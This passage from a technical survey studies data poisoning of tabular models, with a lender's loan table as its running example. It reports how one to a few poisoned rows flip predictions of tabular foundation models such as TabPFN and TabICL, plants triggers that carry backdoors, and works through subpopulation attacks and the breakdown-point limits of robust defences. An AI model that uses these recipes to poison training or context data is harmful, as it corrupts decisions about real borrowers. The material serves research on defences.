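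Logistic regression uses the same weights for every row, so one extra row with ordinary values can hardly change them. One poison row typically changed the predicted probability by 0.003. This fits the label-flipping results of Gupta and colleagues, who needed 42 flips on average to change one prediction of a linear model on a loan table, even when their search succeeded.

The one exception was a table of card payments, where five poison rows flipped 56% of the logistic regression's predictions. The context had 2,400 rows but only four real frauds, and most of the target rows were legitimate payments that the attacker labelled as fraud. The five poison rows were 0.2% of the table but more than half of the rows labelled as fraud, which probably explains their effect.

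Results also varied widely between tables of the same size. Both contexts had 2,400 rows, but for both foundation models, one copy flipped every prediction it targeted in a table of brain-wave measurements and none in a table of pulsar observations. CatBoost was vulnerable on different tables, and one copy flipped 59% of its predictions on the pulsar data.

Alparslan included only tables on which both foundation models performed well, so the averages don't establish a general ranking of the five models. The attack is also deliberately easy to detect. A check for duplicates of each new row, run before the model makes its prediction, finds every poison row but also falsely flags 2% of ordinary test rows on average (29% in a table of mammography data). A near-copy would escape this check, but the study doesn't measure how many near-copies an attack would need.

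### How a single copy changes the outcome

One row can outweigh more than 2,000 others. Alparslan measured what happens inside the two foundation models and found a different process in each.

In its last step, TabPFN gives every context row a weight, and the predicted probability of a class is the total weight of the rows with that label. The table shows the average weights for target rows whose predictions flipped. The figures without an attack are for the target rows that one copy flipped.

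| | Poison rows | Genuine rows with the wrong label | Genuine rows with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 11% | 89% |
| One poison row | 31% | 45% | 23% |
| Three poison rows | 72% | 24% | 4% |

A single poison row usually gets more weight than any other row, but less than half of the total. It succeeds because the genuine rows of the wrong class also gain weight, from 11% to 45%. Three poison copies usually have more than half of the weight by themselves. The target rows where one copy failed had started further from the threshold, with only 3% of the weight on the wrong class.

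TabICL instead converts each row into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a small neural network turns the target row's embedding into a prediction. A row's embedding depends on the context as well as the row's own values. When one copy flipped a prediction, the target row's embedding rotated towards the average embedding of the wrong class. The cosine between its old and new directions averaged 0.78, where 1 means no rotation, and 0.51 with five copies. The class averages hardly moved. Before the attack, about one of the target row's 25 nearest genuine neighbours had the wrong label, and afterwards about 21 did.

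The poison row therefore only has to change where the model places one applicant, not how it represents a whole class. These measurements show what accompanies a flip, but they don't prove what causes it, because Alparslan didn't test the effect of altering the models' internal calculations.

### One group

Changing the predictions for a group usually takes more rows, because the table already contains correct rows from that group. Jagielski and colleagues measured this in their 2020 work on subpopulations, using a census table of 48,843 people. A small neural network predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

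The attacker can't see the training rows but has a separate sample from the same population. The attacker chooses a group, takes that group's rows from the sample, gives them the opposite label and adds them to the training table. The researchers chose groups either by matching people by education, race and gender or by using a clustering algorithm to divide them into 100 clusters of similar people.

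In the paper, the poisoning rate is the number of poison rows divided by the number of genuine group members in the training data, not by the total number of rows. A rate of 2 means two poison rows for every genuine member. The next table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the group's error rate.

| How groups were chosen | Groups averaged | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
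| Education, race and gender | Worst 1 | 31 | 47 | 25 |
| Education, race and gender | Worst 5 | 14 | 21 | 20 |
| Education, race and gender | Worst 10 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Clustering | Worst 1 | 33 | 38 | 67 |
| Clustering | Worst 5 | 19 | 34 | 37 |
| Clustering | Worst 10 | 12 | 24 | 22 |

In the worst cluster, the error rate rose by 67 points. According to the text, this took 48 poison rows, but the results table gives 48 as the size of the cluster, which would mean about 97 poison rows at a rate of 2. Either number is less than 1% of the training table if that table had at least a quarter of the 48,843 rows. At a rate of 1, attacks on the five worst clusters raised the error rate for everyone else by only 1.4 points on average.

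These figures are the worst results among many small groups, so chance probably inflates them. In the worst-hit group matched by education, race and gender, doubling the poison rate from 1 to 2 appeared to reduce the damage from 47 points to 25. The researchers attribute such reversals to the unpredictable way neural networks train. An attacker who needs to harm one particular group can't count on doing as much damage as in the worst case. For example, at a rate of 2, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

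Jagielski and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of rows an attacker needs. It applies to models that predict one class for each group, using only that group's labels. If n rows fall into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k rows, and adding an equal number of rows with flipped labels makes its prediction unreliable. With 10,000 loans in 100 groups, the attacker needs to add at most 100 rows, or about 1% of the final table.

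When one group is much smaller than the others, a second version of the limit is more useful. If the group makes up a share α of the population and the table has n rows, fewer than 2αn poison rows are enough with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−αn/2). The paper gives the example of a table with 1,000 rows and five groups, the smallest of which makes up 1% of the population. The first version puts the limit at 200 poison rows, while the second puts it at 20 with a probability of at least 99.3%.

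The assumption fits methods such as nearest neighbours, which predict from the most similar rows. It doesn't fit an ordinary linear model with 20 attributes, which uses the same weights for every group. Even the neural network in the experiment didn't fully fit the assumption, because no group's accuracy fell to zero at a rate of 2.

### A trigger

If a trigger is rare in the clean data, a few corrupted rows are enough to outnumber the correct rows that contain it. This is how TabDoor could plant a trigger in a large training table using only 37 corrupted rows.

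In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026), Nassiri and colleagues found that ten corrupted rows can be enough to attack models that learn from context. They used two tables of network traffic, in which each row is a connection labelled benign or malicious. Each context had 2,000 rows, half of them malicious. In ten of these rows (0.5%), the attacker set chosen attributes to ten standard deviations above their average and labelled the rows benign.

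The researchers also tested label flipping, in which the attacker relabels malicious rows as benign without adding a trigger. The next table compares the backdoor's success with the model's accuracy after the largest label-flipping attack.

| Data | Model | Triggered malicious rows classified as benign, 10 poison rows | Accuracy after flipping at a setting of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5 | 95.9% | 98.9% |
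| CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL | 99.7% | 88.2% |
| N-BaIoT | TabPFN-2.5 | 100% | 99.6% |
| N-BaIoT | TabICL | 99.7% | 86.9% |

Both models were more than 99% accurate without an attack, so flipping lowered TabPFN-2.5's accuracy by about one percentage point or less and TabICL's by 11 to 13 points. At the 5% and 10% settings, both models were still at least 99% accurate on CIC-IDS2017.

It isn't clear how many labels the attacker flipped. The paper describes the setting as a fraction of the malicious rows, so 20% would be 200 rows, or 10% of the context. For the backdoor, however, the same setting is a fraction of the whole context, so 20% would be 400 rows. Either way, the attacker used at least 20 times as many rows as the backdoor needed and gained much less control. But the two attacks had different goals, and random-looking flips with no trigger were unlikely to give the attacker control over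 chosen connections.

Nassiri and colleagues also included XGBoost as a control, training it on clean rows in both the backdoor and label-flipping tests. Neither attack affected it, but these results don't show how boosted trees cope with poisoned training data. TabDoor and CatBack have both planted backdoors in XGBoost.

A range check easily finds a value ten standard deviations above the average, so the ten-row result applies to unscreened tables. In another experiment, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context, and filled up to 20% of it with rows that closely resembled the opposite class. This had no consistent effect on accuracy. Four hundred of these genuine rows did less harm than the ten corrupted rows, although choosing them differently might do more harm.

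### One row with an extreme value

A single poison row is provably enough to plant a backdoor in some models if the attacker can make its values arbitrarily large. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, assume that the attacker has never seen a training row and knows only general facts, such as the number of rows and the limits on their values.

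The proof is easiest to follow for a linear SVM. It gives each row x a score f·x, the weighted sum of its attributes, and predicts class 1 if the score is zero or more. Training chooses the weights f that minimise

½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ · (f·xᵢ)),

where each label yᵢ is 1 or −1 and C controls how heavily errors count. A row with yᵢ · (f·xᵢ) above 1 has no effect on the weights. Every row below 1 adds C · yᵢ · xᵢ to them.

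The attacker adds a row x_p with label 1, length r and a random direction. If its score were below 1, the row would add C · r² to its own score through the weights. The n clean rows could subtract at most C · n · τ · R · r. Here R is the greatest length of a clean row, and τ is the largest cosine between x_p and any clean row. If r is large enough, the result is above 1, which contradicts the starting assumption. The poison row must therefore have a score of at least 1 whenever

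r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Clean rows always have scores between −B and B. The trigger adds B · x_p to an input, which raises its score by at least B, so every row with the trigger ends up in class 1.

With 10,000 clean rows, R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the poison row has to be about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean row. Doubling the table doubles this length, but the attack still needs only one poison row. The researchers found that much smaller values worked on real data, including tables of spam emails and forest types. They didn't study whether a defender could detect the row, and a basic range check would reject a row close to the theoretical length.

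Peinemann and colleagues also review earlier results with different assumptions. One concerns linear classifiers with more attributes than the clean data really use, which leaves some directions free for a backdoor. With d attributes, an error rate of ε on triggered rows and a failure probability of δ, the number of poison rows in that result is proportional to

(d + 1 + log(1/δ)) / ε.

For 20 attributes, with ε and δ both set to 5%, this comes to 480 times an unspecified constant. The formula doesn't include the size of the clean table.

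### General error

An indiscriminate attack has to change predictions for all kinds of borrowers, so its poison rows have to counteract many more clean rows. In tests by Chang and colleagues, flipping a carefully chosen 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by nearly eight percentage points on average.

Better attacks might need fewer rows, but Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a minimum that applies to every attack that tries to force exact parameters. In such an attack, the attacker picks harmful parameters w for the lender's model, then adds rows so that ordinary training produces them.

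Training settles where the average gradient of the loss is zero. Let g be the average gradient of the clean rows at w, h the average gradient of the poison rows, and ε the number of poison rows divided by the number of clean rows. For training to settle at w, the clean and poison gradients must cancel:

g + ε · h = 0.

If the attacker adds few rows, ε is small and h has to be large. The minimum number of rows therefore depends on the largest gradient a single row can produce.

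In least-squares regression, the gradient of one row is (w·x − y) · x. It grows without limit as the values grow, so a single row can cancel any g, and the attack has no minimum fraction of corrupted rows. In the earlier example, the 100 clean rows each had a gradient of −1 at a slope of 0, and the poison row at x = 10 and y = −10 cancelled them with a gradient of +100. A range check on the values limits the gradient.

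Logistic regression has a limit even without a range check. Write the labels as 1 and −1, and let t = y · (w·x), which is positive when w classifies the row correctly and grows with the model's confidence. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and its gradient is −y · x/(1 + eᵗ). Multiplying this by w gives the part of the gradient that points along w:

−t/(1 + eᵗ).

The attacker usually needs this value to be strongly negative, but its minimum is only about −0.28, at t = 1.28. At t = 0.5 it is −0.19, because a row near the threshold has little effect along w. At t = 5 it is only −0.03, because the model already fits the row well.

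Multiplying the cancellation equation by w gives ⟨w, g⟩ + ε · ⟨w, h⟩ = 0, where the brackets stand for the dot product. Since ⟨w, h⟩ can't be below −0.28, the attacker needs

ε ≥ ⟨w, g⟩/0.28.

⟨w, g⟩ measures how quickly the clean rows' average loss rises if all the weights in w grow in proportion. If it is 0.05, the attacker must add poison rows equal to at least 18% of the clean data, which for 10,000 loans means 1,796 rows, or 15% of the final table. If the attribute values have no limits, that many rows is also enough. If ⟨w, g⟩ is negative, the threshold is zero, and even one sufficiently extreme row is enough.

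### What the threshold does not cover

Few attackers need the trained model to have exact parameters. Halving every weight in a target linear classifier makes it less confident but doesn't change the classes it predicts, and it can greatly reduce the number of poison rows needed. Lu and colleagues give an example with a table of three rows. To produce a model with twice the clean model's weights, an attacker must add poison equal to 67% of the clean data, or 40% of the final table. Halving those weights gives the clean model, which predicts the same classes and needs no poison.

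An attack can also do a lot of damage without reaching its target. The researchers built an attack called Gradient Canceling, which repeatedly adjusts the poison rows to bring g + ε · h closer to zero. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, with a target that would have lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression by 71 points. Reaching that target exactly would have taken more poison rows than clean ones, according to their threshold. They then added poison equal to only 3% of the clean data, a corrupted fraction of 2.9%:

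| Attack | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| An earlier gradient attack, TGDA | 2.8 |
| Gradient Canceling, pixels kept within the clean range | 11 |
| Gradient Canceling, no limits on pixels | 23 |
| Gradient Canceling, aimed at half the target weights, no limits on pixels | 44 |

With the same number of poison rows each time, the loss ranged from 3 to 44 points. A lender therefore can't treat the threshold as a safe level of corruption. The threshold rules out only one set of parameters, and an indiscriminate attacker would accept any of many harmful ones.

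Backdoor attacks can also need fewer corrupted rows than attacks that aim for exact parameters. For SVMs, too, an attacker who wants exact parameters must corrupt a minimum number of rows. The backdoor attack by Peinemann and colleagues needs only one row, because any parameters will do as long as the trigger works.

Other assumptions matter too:

- If the lender limits the attribute values, the attacker still needs at least the threshold number of rows, but that number may no longer be enough.
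- If the attacker overwrites rows, the average gradient of the remaining clean rows changes. Overwriting random images instead of adding new ones made almost no difference on the digits, but Lu and colleagues expect that overwriting the most important ones would do more harm.
- For neural networks, a version of the threshold gives a minimum but no guarantee that an attack with that many rows exists.
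- The theorem doesn't apply to decision trees, which have no gradients.

An older approach calculates the minimum number of corrupted rows needed to reach each target classifier. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) compares this lower bound with the number of rows its own attack uses, including for attacks on groups in a balanced census table of 15,682 rows. If the two numbers are close, no attack on the same target could use many fewer rows. Lu and colleagues object that this bound can be hard to compute even for logistic regression, whereas their threshold needs only one average over the clean rows.

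### When the number matters more than the fraction

The next table puts the main experimental results side by side. They come from different models and data, so only large differences mean much.

| Goal | Model and data | Poison rows | Corrupted fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | TabPFN, 30 tables | 1 | 0.04–0.23% | 65% of predictions flip |
| One prediction | Logistic regression, 30 tables | 5 | 0.2–1.2% | 9% of predictions flip |
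| One group | Neural network, census table | 48 or 97 | Probably under 1% | 67 points more errors in the worst cluster |
| Trigger | TabICL, network traffic | 10 | 0.5% | 99.7% success |
| General error | TabICL, network traffic | 200 or 400 | 10% or 20% | 11 to 13 points of accuracy lost |
| General error | Neural networks, ten tables | 46–160 | 10% | 7.6 points of accuracy lost |

If the lender's table grows from 10,000 loans to 100,000, the attacker may need ten times as many poisoned rows, depending on which clean rows they must outweigh.

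The effect of a copied target row depends mainly on the few rows most similar to it. For a random forest with fully grown trees, one copy works just as well in the larger table, because about 63% of the trees are still trained on it. A larger table is more likely to include genuine duplicates of the target, but with 20 attributes these may remain rare. If no clean row contains the trigger, the larger table adds no rows that counteract it, so ten poison rows might still be enough. In both cases the number of rows is the useful measure, because a fraction makes the larger table look safer than it is.

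When the training set grows, an attack on one group needs more rows only if that group grows too. If the lender expands into a new region, a small group of borrowers elsewhere stays the same size, and attacking it takes the same number of rows as before. If every group grows tenfold, the attack needs about ten times as many. The most informative figure is therefore the number of poison rows divided by the size of the group, which is what Jagielski and colleagues report.

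The fraction of poisoned rows matters most when they have to cancel the combined effect of the whole table. Forcing exact parameters on a logistic regression with ⟨w, g⟩ = 0.05 takes 1,796 extra rows for 10,000 loans and 17,956 for 100,000. Least squares is an intermediate case because an attacker can make up for a larger table with either more rows or, if no range check blocks them, more extreme values.

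Adding more rows also costs an outsider more money, because adding a loan with the label "repaid" means borrowing money and paying it back. An outsider could afford to do this once or ten times, but doing it 1,796 times would take an organised group with plenty of capital. An employee with write access can add 1,796 rows almost as easily as ten, and is limited mainly by the risk that someone notices.

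## Why guarantees usually stop below one half

Many defences against poisoning, including the *Picket* filter by Liu and colleagues, work only if fewer than half of the rows are corrupted. Once an attacker controls half the rows, the table may not contain enough information for any method to find the truth.

Suppose that in 5,000 of the lender's loans, short loans are repaid and long ones default, while the other 5,000 show the opposite. One half is genuine and the attacker invented the other. If the halves swapped roles, the lender would receive the same table. Any training method would therefore produce the same model in both cases, and the model would be wrong in at least one of them. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) make the same argument about averages in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. If the false rows look like the real ones except for a large shift, nothing in the data shows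 which average is right.

For this argument to hold, the bad rows must be numerous and must also form a false pattern as orderly as the real one. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, point out that a few rows lying close to a straight line may be recognisable even if 99% of the data are noise. The argument also applies to part of a table. An attacker who can't corrupt half the table may be able to corrupt half of the rows that decide a particular prediction, and most of the stricter limits below come from attacks of this kind.

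### The median and its breakdown point

Statisticians usually express the limit as the breakdown point, the smallest corrupted fraction that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Frank Hampel introduced the concept in 1968. The mean of 10,000 interest rates has a breakdown point of 1/10,000, because a single row with a large enough value can move it any distance. The median, the middle value of the sorted list, has a breakdown point of one half. If an attacker replaces 4,999 rates with enormous numbers, the middle of the list still consists of genuine rates, but replacing a 5,000th puts an enormous number there.

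Davies and Gather illustrate the limit with six numbers: 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and the same three numbers raised by a constant. If the constant is 100, the list is

1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 101.3, 101.5, 101.8.

If the first three values are genuine, the answer should be near 1.5, and if the last three are, it should be near 101.5. The median is 51.55, which is far from both. Other estimates do no better if they are equivariant, meaning that adding an amount to every value raises the estimate by the same amount. Such an estimate gives answers 100 apart on a clean list around 1.5 and a clean list around 101.5. Its single answer on the corrupted list must therefore be at least 50 away from one of them. The attacker can increase this error without limit by choosing a larger constant.

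An estimate that isn't equivariant can have a breakdown point above this limit. If a lender ignores the data and always answers "12%", the estimate has a breakdown point of 100%. Davies and Gather note that knowing the range of possible values can also raise the breakdown point to 100%. The lender's rule against rates above 40% has this effect because it keeps even the mean between 0% and 40%. The mean could still be wrong by 20 percentage points, so a high breakdown point doesn't mean that an estimate is accurate.

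### Damage below the breakdown point

A lender would care about much smaller errors than the breakdown point describes. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) study the fraction of values an attacker must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. This fraction can't exceed the ordinary breakdown point and can be far smaller.

Suppose the 10,000 rates are spread evenly between 6% and 18%, so the mean and median are both 12%. The attacker replaces the lowest rates with 40%, the highest value the lender accepts.

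| Change in the estimate | Rows needed for the mean | Rows needed for the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | about 300 (3%) | about 830 (8%) |
| 3 percentage points | about 900 (9%) | 2,500 (25%) |
| 5 percentage points | about 1,500 (15%) | about 4,200 (42%) |

Without a range check, the median would be far safer than the mean, because the attacker could move the mean by any of these amounts with one row. The check narrows the gap, so that moving the median takes only about 2.8 times as many rows as moving the mean. An attacker who controls 8% of the rows can move the median by a full percentage point, which cannot be inferred from its breakdown point of one half.

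Guarantees can also weaken as the number of columns grows. A lender might want an estimate of the typical borrower that doesn't depend on how the table presents the data, for instance on whether it lists income and debt or their sum and difference. Such estimates are called affine equivariant. Davies and Gather report that for some data sets with k columns, no affine equivariant estimate has a breakdown point above 1/(k + 1), which is 4.8% for 20 columns. According to *Statistical Barriers to Affine-equivariant Estimation* (2023), several well-known estimates have this low limit, although the breakdown point of one, the Stahel–Donoho estimate, can approach one half. The lender could also take the median of each column separately, which keeps the breakdown point at one half, but the estimate would then depend on how the table presents the data.

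### Random flips

Random label errors come closest to justifying one half as a safe limit. Suppose each label flips with probability η, whatever the row contains. A rule that is wrong about a share R of borrowers then disagrees with a share

η + (1 − 2η) · R

of the labels in the table. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, derives this by adding the cases where the rule is wrong and the label correct to those where the rule is right and the label flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the table, and a rule that is wrong about 10% of borrowers disagrees with 42%. The better rule still looks better, and this remains true for any η below one half. At exactly one half, every rule disagrees with 50% of the labels. Beyond that, the worst rule looks best.

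But the gap between the two rules has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 2, so the lender needs more rows to detect it. Suppose the lender picks whichever of |H| rules disagrees least with the table, and one of those rules is perfect. The chosen rule's error is below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of rows n satisfies

n ≥ 2 · ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε² · (1 − 2η)²).

The next table applies this formula to a million rules, an error below 10% and a probability of 99%.

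| Labels flipped | Increase due to the flips | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3,800 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 6,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 10,600 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 23,900 |
| 40% | 25 times | 95,600 |
| 45% | 100 times | 382,000 |
| 49% | 2,500 times | 9.6 million |

A table of 10,000 loans therefore supports this guarantee only up to a flip rate of about 19%. Diochnos mentions sharper results that need fewer rows, but the number still grows quickly as the flip rate approaches one half.

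The lender also needs an upper limit on the flip rate. Diochnos describes how to estimate one from the table, using the fact that a perfect rule disagrees with a share η of the labels. This wouldn't work well for loans, because no rule predicts repayment perfectly. If the best rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, the lender can't tell how much of that comes from flipped labels and how much from borrowers who are hard to predict.

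The limit is different if the two classes have different flip rates. Suppose 10% of repaid loans carry the label "defaulted", while 60% of defaulted loans carry the label "repaid". In a group where a share p of borrowers really defaulted, the expected share labelled "defaulted" is

0.1 + 0.3 · p.

The apparent default rate still rises with p, so risky groups look riskier than safe ones even though most defaults have the wrong label. In general, the groups stay in the same order as long as the two flip rates add up to less than 100%. The lender must still adjust the threshold, because a group in which half the borrowers defaulted appears to have a default rate of only 25%.

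Diochnos presents a proof by Robert Sloan that the same number of rows is enough when chance decides which labels an attacker can change and the attacker decides whether to change them. Leaving a label alone instead of changing it removes one disagreement from the perfect rule's total and at most one from a bad rule's total, so it never helps the bad rule catch up.

### False rows in random places

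The limit drops sharply if the attacker can replace the whole row whenever such a chance arises. Researchers call this malicious noise. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that if a method must achieve an error below ε for every possible population of borrowers, it can't withstand malicious noise at a rate of

ε/(1 + ε)

or higher. For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 9.1%.

The proof, which Diochnos reconstructs, needs only two kinds of applicant. Suppose 90% of applicants are employees and 10% are farmers. The lender knows that employees repay, but not whether farmers do. The attacker can replace 909 of the 10,000 rows, chosen at random, and turns each into a farmer with the wrong outcome. The remaining 9,091 rows include about 909 genuine farmers with the correct outcome, so the table contains about equal numbers of farmers who repaid and farmers who defaulted. It would look the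 same if the truth about farmers were reversed, so any rule the lender chooses for them will be wrong in one of the two cases, giving an error of 10%.

The same symmetry argument applies to a tenth of the borrowers instead of the whole table. The limit is the same when the attacker adds rows. With 10,000 genuine rows, 1,000 of them for farmers, the attacker must add 1,000 false farmer rows, which make up 9.1% of the final table.

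Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of false rows grows in proportion. If the flips had been random, most of the wrong labels would have gone to employees, and the majority label among farmers would have stayed correct.

### When the attacker chooses the rows

The attacker in the last example corrupted more rows than necessary. Of the 909 rows to be replaced, about 91 belonged to farmers and the other 818 to employees. An attacker with write access to the whole table could instead change the outcomes of 500 of the 1,000 genuine farmers. This creates the same even split by corrupting only 5% of the rows.

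Researchers call this second model nasty noise. The attacker sees the entire clean table, decides which rows to corrupt and may put anything in them. Diochnos classifies it as poisoning rather than noise, because the attacker chooses the rows. Nasty noise describes an employee with access to the lender's database better than malicious noise does.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the lowest error a method can guarantee at a corruption rate of η is η/(1 − η) for malicious noise and 2η for nasty noise. These figures apply to rules that always give the same answer for the same applicant, and rules that sometimes decide at random can do a little better. The table below compares both kinds of noise with random flips, assuming a perfect rule exists and there are enough rows.

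| Corrupted fraction | Random flips | Malicious noise | Nasty noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | close to 0% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 5% | close to 0% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 10% | close to 0% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 20% | close to 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 25% | close to 0% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 33.3% | close to 0% | 50% | 50% |

An error of 50% is no better than tossing a coin, so a guarantee that covers every possible population becomes worthless when an attacker can choose and rewrite a quarter of the rows, well short of half. The lender may do better on a particular population. If farmers made up 30% of applicants and there were no smaller group to attack, corrupting 5% of the rows wouldn't be enough to reverse the majority label among farmers.

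The table shows what is possible with unlimited computing time. Blanc and colleagues found that what is possible for fast methods depends on whether the method has to work for every population. If it does, any fast method that withstands malicious noise can be converted into one that withstands nasty noise at the same rate. The conversion raises the error from ε to about ε · (1 − η) + η, which at the best possible ε gives the 2η in the table.

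If the method only has to work for one known population, no such conversion exists in general. Blanc and colleagues constructed a learning problem that a fast method can solve under malicious noise, but on which no fast method can reach even 51% accuracy when an attacker chooses which rows to corrupt and corrupts only a hundredth as many. A similar problem exists for any other ratio. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. They built these problems from cryptographic functions, so real loan data are unlikely to behave this way. Still, a lender can't assume that a defence proven against randomly placed corruption will also work against an attacker who picks the rows.

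There is an exception for methods that give the same result if someone adds two applicants to the table who are identical except that one repaid and the other defaulted. A method that predicts the majority outcome in each group has this property, because the pair doesn't change the difference between the two counts. Any fast method with this property that withstands malicious noise at some rate can be converted into one that withstands nasty noise at just under half that rate.

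### Local majorities

Farmers made up a tenth of the borrowers, but the attacker can target a much smaller group. Suppose 150 of the lender's 10,000 borrowers are very similar, and all of them repaid. If the attacker changes 76 of their labels to "defaulted", most of the group's labels are false, even though the attacker has corrupted only 0.76% of the table's rows.

The attack needs even fewer changes if the group's labels were already divided. As with the self-employed borrowers earlier, the number of flips only needs to exceed half the difference between the two label counts. Subpopulation attacks exploit the same weakness by adding rows.

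A lender who knows that fewer than 1% of all rows are corrupt can't safely conclude that fewer than half of these 150 are, unless the errors were spread at random across the table.

An attacker who corrupts just over half of the labels in one part of a table can make a model wrong on that whole part. In an example from Diochnos, applicants answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and the correct class depends only on the number of "yes" answers. If every combination of answers is equally likely, about 11.1% of applicants answer "yes" 13 or 14 times. An attacker who flips just over half of the labels in each of these two groups corrupts about 5.6% of the table. A model that predicts the majority label for each number of "yes" answers will then misclassify everyone in both groups, for an error of 11.1%. In general, the attacker needs to corrupt only slightly more than ε/2 of the labels to cause an error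 of at least ε.

Some models are less exposed. A linear model uses the same weights for every borrower, which protects the group if it follows the same pattern as everyone else. If the group is different, the linear model may get it wrong even without an attack. A model that can learn patterns specific to small groups has to rely on small numbers of rows, and an attacker needs few corrupted rows to outnumber them.

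### Half the rows, but few of the cells

The discussion so far has allowed every cell in a corrupted row to be false. Often only a few cells are wrong. Liu, Park and colleagues (2021) study this case in *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption*. In the loan table, an attacker who changes one attribute cell in each of 5,000 rows corrupts half of the rows but only 2.5% of the attribute cells.

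The paper compares three attackers who try to distort the estimated mean of all columns together:

- The first corrupts a fraction ε of the rows and may change every cell in them.
- The second corrupts up to a fraction ρ of the cells in each column, and can spread them over different rows.
- The third corrupts a fraction α of all the cells, wherever they do the most damage.

The last two attackers differ in where they can place 5,000 corrupted cells. The second must spread them evenly, with 250 in each of the 20 columns. Half of the rows may then contain an error, but 97.5% of the values in each column are correct, so the column medians hardly move. The third can put all 5,000 in the income column, so that half of all incomes are false and their median can be arbitrarily wrong.

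The next table gives the error that even the best possible method can't avoid on normally distributed data with d columns. Errors are relative to the data's usual spread and leave out constant factors. The table's last column applies when some data columns can be computed exactly from others, and m measures how strong these dependencies are.

| Attacker's limit | Error without exact dependencies | Error with exact dependencies |
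|---|---|---|
| ε of the rows | ε | ε |
| ρ of the cells in each column | between ρ · √d and ρ · d | at most ρ · d/m |
| α of all cells | α · d | α · d/m |

If each limit is 2% and the table has 20 columns, the error is about 0.02 for the first attacker, between 0.09 and 0.4 for the second and 0.4 for the third. The third attacker can cause 20 times as much error as the first because it can spread the same number of corrupted cells over 20 times as many rows. The formula for the third attacker holds only while α · d is below one half, so with 20 columns it applies only if fewer than 2.5% of the cells are corrupted.

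### How dependencies between columns help

Dependencies help because the lender can use correct cells to repair wrong ones. Suppose a table lists each borrower's monthly income, monthly debt payments and the money left over. The lender can calculate any one of these from the other two, but can't restore a row that is missing two of them. The number m is the smallest number of missing cells that can make a row impossible to restore, so here m is 2.

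If 20 columns are different weighted sums of five underlying quantities, m is almost always 16. The error for the third attacker then falls from 20 · α to 1.25 · α. The guarantee also covers far more corruption, up to 40% of the cells if the attacker deletes values and up to 20% if the attacker replaces them.

Replaced values are harder to repair than missing ones because the lender doesn't know which values were replaced. If the income is $5,000, the payments are $2,000 and the money left over is $4,000, at least one of the numbers is false, but it could be any of the three. Liu, Park and colleagues show that repairing replaced cells can in general take an impractical amount of computing, even when the dependencies are known. They offer a faster method with a weaker guarantee. If the cells are missing instead and the dependencies are known, the lender only needs to solve a set of linear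 equations.

The researchers tested the approach on five public data sets by deleting the smallest values in each column, which biases the averages. One method filled the gaps using dependencies it had learned from the remaining cells, then took the mean. On three data sets, it always beat taking the mean or median of each column separately. On the other two, its error was up to half that of the other methods when few values were missing, but became large when many were. Deleting every incomplete row did worse than ignoring the gaps, because it threw away the correct cells in those rows.

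These tests didn't include false values, which an attacker would be more likely to use. A loan table also has few exact dependencies. The amount, term and rate determine the instalment, but income and occupation only suggest a plausible loan amount. The lender can use a loose relationship to spot an unlikely value, but not to restore the correct one with certainty.

### Using trusted rows to go past one half

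A lender can sometimes learn from a table in which most rows are false, but only with extra information to distinguish the real pattern from the false ones. This can be a small set of trusted rows, such as loans the lender has checked against original documents. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning. They assume that the trusted rows come from the same population as the genuine rows, and that at least a known fraction α of the remaining table is genuine.

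The untrusted table narrows the possibilities to a few candidate answers, and the trusted rows show which one is right. In the example with two opposite rules for short and long loans, a handful of checked loans would be enough to tell which rule is real. The number of trusted rows needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from ten candidates to a hundred roughly doubles it.

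For an ordinary loan table, the benefit may be small. When α is at most one half, Charikar and colleagues' method estimates the mean of all columns with an error of about σ/√α, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, where σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. If a quarter of the rows are genuine, the error is about 2σ. But the lender could instead ignore the untrusted table and average k trusted rows, which gives an error of at most about σ · √(d/k) for d columns. With 20 columns, five trusted rows bring this bound down to 2σ. With 10,000 columns, it would take 2,500, so the untrusted table becomes much more useful.

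### A list instead of one answer

Without trusted rows, the lender can settle for a short list of answers that is guaranteed to contain a good one, an approach called list-decodable learning. It assumes that the genuine rows have some regular structure, such as limited spread, but assumes nothing about the false ones.

The length of the list depends on how many false patterns the attacker can create. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) explains that if only a fraction γ of the rows is genuine, the table can contain 1/γ equally plausible clusters. For example, if 2,500 of the 10,000 loans are genuine, the attacker can arrange the other 7,500 in three clusters of 2,500, so the lender's list needs at least four answers. An attacker who creates many more clusters has too few rows to make each as large as the real one.

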